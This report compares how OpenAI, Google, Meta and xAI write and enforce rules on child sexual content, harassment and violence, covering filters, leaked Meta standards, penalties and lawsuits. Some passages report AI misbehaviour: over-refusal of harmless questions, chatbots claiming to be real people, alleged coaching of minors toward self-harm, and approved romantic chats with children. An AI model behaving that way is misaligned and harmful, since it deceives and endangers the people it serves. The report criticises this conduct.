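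Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples in the revised Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Most requests to justify violence are difficult cases, so a model trained on easy ones could learn little more than how to handle clear requests, such as those from a terrorist or a schoolchild. He also objects that the revision's explanation of what root-level rules are for puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law.

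He also contrasts the Spec, which relies on principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character, and he thinks the difference may have grown. Rules make it easier for outsiders to check whether a model has misbehaved, but a model can still break them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, points to significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do. With the February 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI also began collecting challenging prompts to measure how well its models follow each principle.

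### Adult sexual content and the user's age

The usage policy doesn't forbid sexual content about consenting adults. The February 2025 Spec put erotica in the "sensitive" class, which permits it in appropriate contexts. Neither document guarantees such content to every adult who asks.

This makes age matter more than it does at Anthropic, which bans all sexually explicit content. If a user asks for an explicit scene between two students, a model that is allowed to write some erotica has to decide whether the students are adults and consider whether the user is an adult too.

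OpenAI gives extra content protections to users who say they are under 18, and it also predicts which users are minors. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's November 2025 safety blueprint called for automatic age checks and for chatbots to refuse intimate roleplay with minors. If OpenAI requires stronger evidence before treating a user as a minor, it will annoy fewer adults, but more teenagers will get the adult version.

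Since December 2025, the Model Spec has included a set of principles for users under 18, which apply in addition to the rest of the Spec. The first is to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals. The others are to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers neither as adults nor with condescension, and to set clear expectations. OpenAI has also strengthened the safeguards for teenagers in its products around graphic violence and around dangerous, romantic or sexual roleplay.

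In August 2026 OpenAI combined these protections in a version called ChatGPT for Teens. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that it reminds teenagers to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours. Parents and teenagers can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and OpenAI has done more to stop the chatbot from expressing personal feelings toward users. This last change matters because a chatbot that professes affection can drift into romantic roleplay without anyone asking for a sexual scene.

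Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively and found that it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). The group published its verdict less than two months after the launch.

OpenAI announced further limits for teenagers that month. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give under-18s less practical information about weapons. OpenAI is working to apply these limits whenever it predicts that a user is a minor, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. A sixteen-year-old who hunts with his father will therefore get vaguer answers about rifles than his father does. Constantin adds that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

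### Immediate bans and 24-hour pauses

OpenAI has published two descriptions of what happens to people who use ChatGPT in connection with child sexual abuse, which at first seem to conflict. In one, from September 2025, OpenAI stated that its child-safety team reports every instance of CSAM to NCMEC, "including uploads and requests", and immediately bans the account. If there is evidence of ongoing abuse, the team investigates further and sends NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling.

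In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a milder response to attempts to find abusive material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT now interrupts these attempts with a warning that explains the consequences and directs the person to help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the person's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, although specialist support remains available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

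The two descriptions fit together if they cover different conduct:

| Conduct | What happens to the account | Report to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading CSAM or trying to generate it | Immediate ban | Yes, to NCMEC |
| Trying to get sexual fiction about minors | Ban | To NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved |
| Trying to find abusive material | Warning and 24-hour pause; longer restrictions or closure if repeated | Possible after repeated violations |

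The word "requests" in the 2025 statement is ambiguous. If it means requests to create CSAM, as the rest of the statement suggests, a search for existing material was never clearly subject to an immediate ban. If it also covers requests for help finding CSAM, OpenAI has softened its response to a first attempt. The first reading fits the two texts better, but it oddly means that OpenAI immediately bans someone who asks for a sexual story about an invented child and only warns someone who looks for sexual images of real children for the first time.

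The legal duty to report may explain part of the difference. An uploaded abuse image is strong evidence of a crime that OpenAI must report, while a clumsy search that finds nothing may show only that someone is thinking about committing one. Some searches will show more than that, and a company is still legally required to report those even if its own rules call only for a warning.

OpenAI says its aim is prevention, and its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the warnings as "interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". The company took advice from Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which both work to prevent child sexual abuse, and from two academics. One of them, Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages.

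A warning can reach someone who has not yet found any abuse material and might stop. An immediate ban would probably send that person to another website without any offer of help. A lighter first penalty also makes mistakes less harmful. If a survivor asks whether pictures of her own abuse are still online and the system misreads the question, losing the conversation and a day's access to ChatGPT is bad, but a permanent ban and a report to NCMEC would be much worse.

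One objection is that a determined offender gets another chance and learns that OpenAI has noticed him. He could then reword his requests or move to a different service. OpenAI has partly addressed the risk of his moving by joining Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation on their platforms.

OpenAI increasingly responds to violence in stages too. When a user's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT becomes more cautious with information that someone could misuse. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company notifies parents with linked accounts if their teenager breaks the rules on violence. In the most serious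 cases, OpenAI can refer a user to the police.

Most of these measures respond to signs of danger, so a calm defence of an old assassination shouldn't trigger them, but a long series of admiring questions about recent killers might, even if no single question broke a rule.

### What OpenAI asks of developers

Developers who build on OpenAI's models are responsible for making sure their users follow the law. Tools aimed at minors may not allow sexually explicit or suggestive content. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* gives practical advice on preventing, detecting and responding to CSAM. OpenAI released it on the same day as the warnings and a free classifier for abuse images.

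OpenAI suggests that developers send a safety identifier with each request, a unique string that stands for one user of their app. Suppose a homework app has 10,000 users and one of them uploads CSAM. The identifier lets OpenAI tell the developer which user was responsible, so one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt the service for everyone else. Without it, OpenAI could trace the upload only to the app. OpenAI advises developers to hash email addresses or usernames first, so that the identifier doesn't reveal who the person is.

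To detect known CSAM, OpenAI recommends perceptual hashing, which can recognise an image even after someone has resized, compressed or otherwise altered it. Developers need both the matching software and a list of known hashes, and some suppliers offer only one. NCMEC's lists include one for AI-generated CSAM. To detect new images, developers need a classifier such as Thorn's or Google's. OpenAI warns that its general moderation tool, which scores text and images for several kinds of harm, is no substitute.

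The guidance also covers children who ask for help. If a child reports that sexual images of them are on the platform, the developer should direct them to a service that can help remove the images, such as NCMEC's Take It Down. If a child is in immediate danger, the developer should contact emergency services and tell the child how to reach them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how to respond when someone discloses sexual abuse to an AI system.

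Much of this is advice, which OpenAI describes as a starting point and not "a universal standard of care". A small company can begin with clear rules, a way for users to report problems, and registration with NCMEC or a local hotline. For products that carry greater risk, such as those with image editing, livestreaming or private connections between users, OpenAI says companies should consider risk assessments before launch, several layers of detection, and human review of the most serious cases, with support for the reviewers.

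## Google: a short policy with exceptions and adjustable filters

Developers who build on Google's Gemini models can choose how much harassment or hate speech a filter lets through, but they can't adjust the filter for child sexual abuse material. The rules behind these filters are in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which is about a page long. It has four sections, each with a command and a list of mostly one-line examples, and applies wherever a Google product refers to it.

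Google last modified the policy on 17 December 2024, and ConductAtlas found the same text still in force on 21 October 2026. The policy is much older than the rules Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote in November 2026.

### "Relates to" and "facilitates"

Google bans generating or distributing content that "relates to" child sexual abuse or exploitation. It also bans content that "facilitates" terrorism, non-consensual intimate imagery, hate speech, harassment or violence. Google doesn't define either term. In ordinary English, a text relates to abuse if abuse is its subject, and it facilitates violence if it makes violence easier to commit.

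If a woman asked Gemini to help with a memoir about the sexual abuse she survived as a child, Google's ban on child sexual content would cover the memoir because of its subject, even if it contained no sexual description. The ban would also cover a newspaper's report of her abuser's trial. The rule on violence would allow a memoir about a violent father and a report of his trial for assault, because neither text helps anyone commit violence.

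The policy is less clear about an essay excusing violence. The newspaper column about the landlord gives no practical help to anyone who wants to punch him, so on the ordinary reading Google allows it. Google also names "the incitement of violence" separately, which would be unnecessary if facilitating violence already included arguing for it. This weakens the objection that excusing a punch facilitates violence by making the next one more likely. An essay excusing child sexual abuse, however, clearly breaks the policy, because it relates to abuse whatever effect it has on readers.

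The column was more likely to violate the previous version. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) banned content that "facilitates, promotes, or incites violence", and "promotes" could easily cover a defence of the punch. Google dropped "promotes" in 2024, but its announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, described the rewrite as simpler language with no new policies and no change in enforcement. Google may therefore still treat praise of violence as a violation, although the policy no longer mentions it.

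The same rewrite broadened the harassment rule. In 2023, Google banned methods of harassment or bullying used to intimidate, abuse or insult people, so the rule covered insults only as part of harassment or bullying. Google now bans content that facilitates "harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse, or the insulting of others", which covers insults on their own.

This rule is wider than Anthropic's, because an insult doesn't have to humiliate or frighten anyone. It prohibits the ten jokes about a classmate's haircut and a best man's speech that calls the groom a terrible cook. Read literally, it also prohibits a restaurant review that calls the chef a fraud. Google surely doesn't want to punish all of these, so the rule depends heavily on selective enforcement or exceptions.

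### An exception that covers every rule

The policy ends with one sentence allowing Google to make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harms.

In 2023 only the ban on sexually explicit content had an exception, which automatically exempted scientific, educational, documentary and artistic work. The new exception can apply to any rule, but Google decides when to grant it. A sex-education teacher's explicit diagrams, which the old ban did not cover, are now banned unless Google makes an exception. The policy gives no procedure for requesting one.

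The sentence does not exclude child sexual content from the exception. Google needs the exception there more than anywhere else, because "relates to" is so broad. Without it, the survivor's memoir, the trial report and a course that teaches school staff to recognise grooming would all be violations.

The exception can't make CSAM acceptable, since the same policy bans breaking the law and Google can't waive criminal law. It is harder to apply to material that may be lawful but still sexualises a child. A novelist who wants a sexual scene involving a fourteen-year-old character could appeal to "artistic considerations", and Google's policy, unlike Anthropic's, doesn't rule that out. Google's other rules suggest that it would refuse her request, but she couldn't learn that from the usage policy.

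### What the Gemini app should produce

Google has separate rules for Gemini's answers. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists the kinds of output the model should avoid, and Google trains the model to follow this "narrow set of policy guidelines".

The guidelines forbid outputs, including CSAM, that "exploit or sexualise" children. This is a much better test than "relates to", because it allows the memoir and the trial report but not the novelist's scene. A separate guideline against depicting rape, sexual assault or sexual abuse may still limit the survivor. Gemini could help her organise the book and write about the aftermath of the abuse, but it might refuse to write the abuse itself.

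The guideline on harassment covers malicious attacks, bullying and threats. It doesn't mention insults, so Gemini can write the best man's speech even though the usage policy, read literally, forbids users from asking for it. The same guideline forbids dehumanising people, or advocating discrimination against them, because of a legally protected characteristic. Google's examples include comparing an ethnic group to animals.

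Google restricts descriptions of violence more than opinions about it. Gemini should not produce "sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional", such as excessive gore. Anthropic used to have a similar restriction. Google's guidelines forbid inciting violence, including calls to attack, injure or kill people, but they have no rule against defending a past attack. Gemini can therefore write a calm essay defending Brutus for killing Caesar, but a horror writer may have trouble getting a very bloody account of the same murder.

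Google takes educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses into account when it judges Gemini's outputs. As in the usage policy, it doesn't make an exception to this for the child-safety rule. Google acknowledges that Gemini will sometimes break the guidelines, because a language model gives different responses each time.

The app has other protections besides the model's training. According to Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, some checks look for known CSAM and others assess whether a query breaks Google's policies, including extra rules for teenagers. If a query fails a check, the app blocks it or gives a safer answer. An outside test, Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025), rated both the under-13 and teenage versions "High Risk". It found that the filters gave some protection but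 let through some inappropriate material, and that both versions looked like the adult product with safety features added.

### The filters that developers can adjust

Developers who reach Gemini through Google's API get a set of filters that work separately from the model. Google's *Safety settings* describes five adjustable categories:

| Category | What the filter looks for |
|---|---|
| Harassment | Abusive or threatening content, or content intended to bully, torment or ridicule |
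| Hate speech | Content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes |
| Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit material |
| Dangerous | Content that promotes, facilitates or enables dangerous activities |
| Jailbreak | Prompts designed to bypass the filters |

None of these categories covers violence in general. An older version of Google's *Safety settings*, written for the PaLM API that came before Gemini's, had one called "Violent" that did. Under the current categories, an essay praising the murder of an ethnic minority could count as hate speech. The column about the landlord doesn't fit any category very well, unless the filter treats punching people as a dangerous activity that the column promotes.

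For each category, the filter rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. The developer picks a threshold for blocking. "Block few" stops only content rated high, "Block some" also stops medium, and "Block most" stops low as well. The developer can also choose "Off".

The adjustable filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google originally set the default to "Block some" in every category, and later moved most categories to "Block none" for newer stable models. Google leaves the extra filters off because it considers the models themselves safe enough for most uses. A developer who keeps the default settings therefore relies on Gemini's training to stop harassment.

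Probability is an odd basis for filtering because it measures how sure the classifier is that content is unsafe, not how severe the content is. Google compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence may get a higher probability of being unsafe, though most people would consider the second more violent. A strict threshold can therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

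Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, partly addresses this problem. Its filters give a severity score as well as a probability score, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. By default, the API blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. Developers can switch to probability alone, which is the only option in Google Cloud's web console.

### One rude reply at four settings

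Google's documentation includes a sample program that shows how much the threshold matters. The program instructs Gemini to "be as mean as possible" and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. In one run, the filter gave the reply a harassment probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, and rated both as medium. The program had selected "Block most", so the filter withheld the reply. Google's definitions determine what would happen to the same reply at each setting:

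| Setting | Ratings that trigger a block | The rude reply |
|---|---|---|
| Off | None | Passes |
| Block few | High | Passes |
| Block some | Medium or high | The filter blocks it |
| Block most | Low, medium or high | The filter blocks it |

The text is equally rude in all four rows. A developer making a comedy app might choose "Block few", and one making a homework app might choose "Block most".

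The sample may also be a false alarm, because Google Cloud defines harassment as comments "targeting another individual" and the universe is not an individual. Gemini may have insulted the user as well, but there is no way to check, because the filter doesn't return what it blocks.

In another published run of the same prompt, the harassment probability was 0.0003, so the reply passed even at "Block most". The filter scores Gemini's reply, and Gemini writes a new one each time, so the second list was probably milder. A developer who tests a prompt once could therefore misjudge whether the filter will block later replies.

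The same severity score can get different ratings in different categories. In Google's examples, 0.22 counts as medium for harassment, while 0.28 counts as low for hate speech. Google doesn't publish the cut-off points, so developers have to test the settings on their own material. The "Off" setting returns no scores, but some customers can use another setting that returns them without blocking anything, which lets them apply their own rules.

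### Protections that stay on

Developers can't switch off the protections for children. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* explains that all Gemini models have built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, which apply to every prompt and response. On Google Cloud, a fixed filter for CSAM can reject the prompt or stop the reply partway through. The developer then receives a code for "prohibited content", which Google says usually means CSAM.

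Developers can't adjust Gemini's filter for child sexual abuse material, so it rules out exceptions more firmly than the usage policy does. Even if Google decided that a novelist's project deserved an exception, the developer of her writing app would have no setting to change. The drawback is that a charity using Gemini to sort survivors' testimony can't loosen the filter if it wrongly flags their accounts as abuse material.

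Google's documentation lists no fixed filter specifically for harassment or the justification of violence. A customer who turns off the harassment filter and then uses Gemini to bully someone is still violating the usage policy.

### How Gemini performed in Google's tests

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publishes a model card with each major model, a short document that includes safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), from September, compares that model with its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The automated tests gave these results, in percentage points:

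| Test | Change | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text replies | -0.4 | Slightly better |
| Safety across several languages | +5.4 | Worse |
| Safety of replies to images | 0.0 | Same |
| Unjustified refusals | +1.1 | Slightly worse |

Google DeepMind calls the drop in other languages slight, but it is by far the largest change in the table. The card omits the starting violation rate, so readers can't tell whether violations rose from, say, 1% to 6.4%, which would be alarming, or from 40% to 45.4%, which would mean the model was already bad. The card also doesn't separate harassment from violence or sexual content, so the lapses could be in any of them.

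Reviewers found that the flagged replies were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. That is somewhat reassuring, but the replies judged "not egregious" could still include many insults.

For child safety, specialist teams outside the model's development team tested Gemini by hand, and it met the thresholds that Google's child-protection experts set for launch. The card doesn't give the thresholds or the model's scores, so outsiders can't tell how often Gemini produced something it shouldn't have.

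These results may not apply to the Gemini 4 models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a separate card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026.

### Warnings, restrictions and appeals

Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, gives attempts to generate content related to child sexual abuse as one example of misuse. Its other examples include fraud, privacy violations and attempts to get around safety protections. The list, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't include harassment or violence.

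If Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email. If the user repeatedly violates the policy, Google may restrict their use of its AI products, their Google account, or both. The page doesn't set a separate penalty for child sexual content, whereas OpenAI promises an immediate ban for uploading CSAM. Google may still act faster under its other terms.

Restricting someone's Google account can do more damage than cutting off their access to a chatbot, because many people keep their email, photographs and documents there. A parent who emails a photo of a sick child to a paediatrician could lose access to their email as well as the chatbot if Google restricts the account by mistake. Users can appeal through a link in the restriction notice.

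## Meta: the leaked internal rules for its chatbots

Google publishes its guidelines for Gemini's answers, but Meta's detailed chatbot rules became public through a leak. In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

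Meta wrote the standards for the staff and contractors who build and train its chatbots. A usage policy can simply ban harassment, but a contractor has to decide whether a particular reply counts as harassment. Meta's standards labeled sample replies as acceptable or unacceptable, so a contractor could compare a new reply with the closest example.

If an example is wrong, every contractor who follows it repeats the mistake, and the chatbot may learn it from their judgements. Meta also noted in the document that its standards for "acceptable" replies did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers, so a contractor could pass a reply that nobody at the company wanted.

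### Where Meta drew the line on children

According to *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025), the standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to praise a child's physical attractiveness. One approved example of such praise involved an eight-year-old. The standards prohibited a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable or describing sexual acts to a child in roleplay.

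Meta also banned sexualising children. The ban is consistent with the examples only if "sexualising" means describing sexual acts or sexual desirability, and excludes romance and compliments. A contractor applying that definition would look for explicit words, and so would not flag a declaration of love.

Romance can present a child as an object of sexual interest without explicit language. Groomers often begin with affection and flattery, and romantic messages from a chatbot could make the same attention from an adult seem normal to a child. The rule about desirability also left a gap because it covered only children under 13. For a fourteen-year-old, a contractor would have had to rely on the rule about sexual acts or on Meta's broader policies.

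Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said already prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

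The document prohibits calling young children sexually desirable but allows praise of their looks, which suggests that someone thought about where to draw the line and drew it in a bad place. Three departments can approve 200 pages without anyone checking each example, so a mistake is possible, but it seems unlikely because the passages fit together so well.

Court documents released in January 2026 give some support to this reading. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. According to these documents, Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions (chatbots designed for personal relationships) even though safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions.

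Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Zuckerberg's position roughly matches the standards, which forbade explicit talk but allowed companionship. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking". The state had an interest in choosing the most damaging documents, so they may leave out other parts of the debate inside Meta.

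### Demeaning statements and violent images

Meta's standards prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected attribute. The exception allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It presumably also allowed a contemptuous joke about people who stammer, which OpenAI's rules for its models forbid.

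Meta had no comment on the racial example. Stone told Reuters that the company had not revised the other passages the agency had asked about, so the August 2025 withdrawal covered only part of what Reuters had found. The Decoder (2025) linked the leaked rules to Meta's push against "woke AI".

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that Meta would allow such material. She distinguished a platform that lets a user post something troubling from a company whose own product writes it. A social network can defend leaving a racist post online by citing its users' freedom of speech, but that defence is much weaker when the company's chatbot wrote the post.

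For pictures of violence, the standards drew lines by severity:

| Requested picture | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children fighting | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic image of one girl impaling another |
| A man disembowelling a woman | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | The man attacking her with it |
| Someone hurting an old man | Punches and kicks | Death or gore |

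These lines are fairly easy to apply, because a contractor can see whether a picture contains gore and doesn't have to guess why the user wants it. They also allow a good deal of violence, including a picture of the tenant punching his landlord, even if the landlord is eighty.

The examples Reuters described concern the depiction of violence, not its justification. They would not help a contractor judge the newspaper column defending the punch, because the column could contain no gore.

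Meta also let its chatbots answer some requests with a different picture instead of refusing. They had to reject requests for fully nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, but if a user asked for a topless picture, they could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

### What the revised rules changed

The day before Meta's next changes became news, Common Sense Media (2025) published a risk assessment of Meta AI, which was open to users as young as 13. The group found that the chatbots readily promoted suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, and regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real. It strongly recommended that nobody under 18 use them.

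Meta then said it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance, and to direct them to professional support. The Decoder reports that Meta also limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity, cutting off their access to personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway called the changes temporary.

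Within weeks, the news site Business Insider obtained revised guidelines for contractors. According to TechBriefly (2025), these bar any content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. The word "endorses" extends the ban to an essay that excuses abuse, even if the essay would help nobody commit it. The guidelines also bar romantic roleplay whenever the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one.

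The new line depends mainly on who is taking part. Contractors no longer have to decide how sensual a reply to a child may be, and many requests have a clear answer:

| Request | Under the revised guidelines |
|---|---|
| A fifteen-year-old asks for a love story like *Romeo and Juliet* | Acceptable if it is neither sexual nor sensual |
| She asks the chatbot to play Romeo to her Juliet | Unacceptable, because she and the chatbot become the lovers |
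| She asks whether to hold her date's hand | Unacceptable, because it is advice to a minor about physical intimacy |
| An adult asks the chatbot to play a fifteen-year-old in a romance | Unacceptable |
| A school nurse asks how grooming works | Acceptable in general terms |

A rule this simple also blocks sensible answers. In the hand-holding row, the girl's question is innocent and she might benefit from such an answer, but contractors have to reject all advice of this kind.

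Contractors still have to use judgement when the subject is abuse. The guidelines define "discuss" as "providing information without visualization", so a chatbot may explain that abusers isolate their victims but may not narrate a scene of an abuser doing so. Contractors can approve discussion of child sexualisation as a topic but must reject content that would "describe or discuss" a minor in a sexualised way. These rules are consistent if the first covers the subject in general and the second covers a particular child, real or fictional. A survivor's memoir is still hard to classify because it is about a particular child.

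According to Fox News's summary, the same guidelines forbid chatbots from sexualising children under 13 "in any way", wording that looks left over from the old age limit. TechBriefly reports that they bar sexualised descriptions of any minor, and Fox News also lists a ban on roleplay that portrays a character under 18. Teenagers therefore now seem to have most of the protection that younger children have.

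In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use the general Meta AI assistant.

Rules for that assistant leaked the following month. KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which obtained Meta's guidelines for conversations with under-18s. The guidelines barred the assistant from giving advice or opinions about sexual health, or any information that would help a user get an abortion.

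Meta responded that its AIs "provide factual information on sexual health but refrain from offering advice or opinions", according to Catholic World Report's *Meta blocks AI chatbot from discussing abortion with minors*. That fits the first rule but not the second, since a clinic's address is a fact. Meta was first criticized for allowing its chatbots to court children and, within about six months of the first leak, for preventing the chatbots from answering teenagers' medical questions.

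### Inquiries and court cases

Politicians reacted to the first leak almost immediately. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, demanded Meta's full rule book and enforcement manuals. Fox News reports that Meta missed his first deadline, citing a technical issue, and then began to hand over documents. Senator Markey, a Democrat, wrote to Meta urging it to keep minors away from its chatbots entirely. He also noted that Meta's standards included examples about children, even though the company supposedly bars them from its platforms.

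The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, opened a wider inquiry into companion chatbots. It covers Meta and other companies, including Alphabet, Snap, OpenAI and xAI, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*.

New Mexico's case went furthest, with a jury ordering Meta in March 2026 to pay $375 million in civil penalties after finding that the company knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered new safeguards, including restrictions on AI chatbots and a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18. The order protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal.

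The chatbot documents were one part of a case that mostly concerned Facebook and Instagram as social networks, so the penalties don't measure the harm done by chatbots.

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the settlement's value at up to $17.1 billion, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The measures listed in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) include time limits, a night-time block and hidden like counts, but none is specific to AI chatbots.

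The settlement could still affect them in one way, because it requires Meta to be able to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart with a required accuracy within a year. The ban on romantic roleplay with minors works only if Meta knows who is a minor. Otherwise, a fourteen-year-old who gives an adult birthday would get the adult chatbot. Meta has promised better technology for finding such accounts. Huamani and Schuettler explain that checking the youngest users is harder because federal privacy law restricts collecting data from children under 13.

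An independent auditor will check whether Meta keeps to the agreement. Bansal and Hendrix quote an expert who expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never see how well the age checks work.

Two months after the settlement, nearly all of the state attorneys general told Congress that the deal didn't go far enough and urged lawmakers to pass stronger protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

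States have also gone to court over other chatbot companies. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached minors toward self-harm, and that Texas filed its own suit nine days later. When Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale of the business or its assets. A buyer could otherwise acquire many intimate conversations with teenagers. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites concerns about privacy as well as safety.

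### Laws on companion chatbots

State legislatures have started to write their own rules. New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, for instance by maintaining a relationship over many conversations. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

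The sexual-content rules in the California bill do not cover romance. A chatbot that told a fourteen-year-old it was in love with her would not break them, so on this point the law is close to Meta's original standards and weaker than the revised ones. The duties also depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, which gives a company some reason not to check ages too carefully.

According to Mills, New York and California both enacted further child-safety laws on AI in October 2026.

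### Meta's public terms

Meta's general terms of service make its AI products subject to separate Meta AI terms, according to ConductAtlas' *AI Products Subject To Meta AI Terms*. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gives harmful, discriminatory and sexual material as examples of AI-generated content that those terms treat as unacceptable.

A user who asked for the paragraph on race and intelligence would have breached the terms by requesting discriminatory material, but a contractor following the leaked standards would have approved the chatbot's reply. The terms' general ban on sexual material clearly covers the sexual story about a fourteen-year-old character. Whether it also covers a romance without sex depends on the same question that caused the trouble in 2025.

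Meta reorganised its AI terms in 2026. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* counted a drop from 14 prohibited activities to eight. The six deleted items copied bans in the European Union's AI Act on practices such as predictive policing and scraping faces from the internet, and none concerned child sexual content, violence or harassment. Somantix Ledger's next issue, *The Rest*, reported that Meta had put six such bans into its global acceptable use policy and split the AI terms into versions for the UK, Brazil, the European Economic Area and everywhere else.

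Separate rules cover what people post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's public standard on child sexual exploitation forbids praising or supporting it as well as depicting it, so a post excusing abuse violates the standard even if it contains nothing explicit. Meta's downloadable Llama models have their own use policy.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a document about how their models should answer. Meta declined to give Reuters its updated standards in 2025, and the later versions became public through Business Insider and Mother Jones. Meta's AI terms describe sexual material as unacceptable but don't specify whether the chatbot may tell a child that it loves her.

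## xAI: sexualised images made by Grok

In the last days of 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting huge numbers of sexualised pictures of women and children on the social network X, which xAI also owned. xAI's rules already forbade much of what users were asking Grok to do, whereas Meta's leaked rules had approved some of the replies that caused its scandal. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from 2 January that year, banned "the sexualization or exploitation of children" and pornographic depictions of people's likenesses. In it, xAI also promised to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC.

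### From the first images to the block

Grok has a public account on X. Users could ask it to alter a photograph of a real person, and the account would post the result publicly, where the person in the photograph could also see it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) traces this use to the summer of 2025, but it became widely popular only in December.

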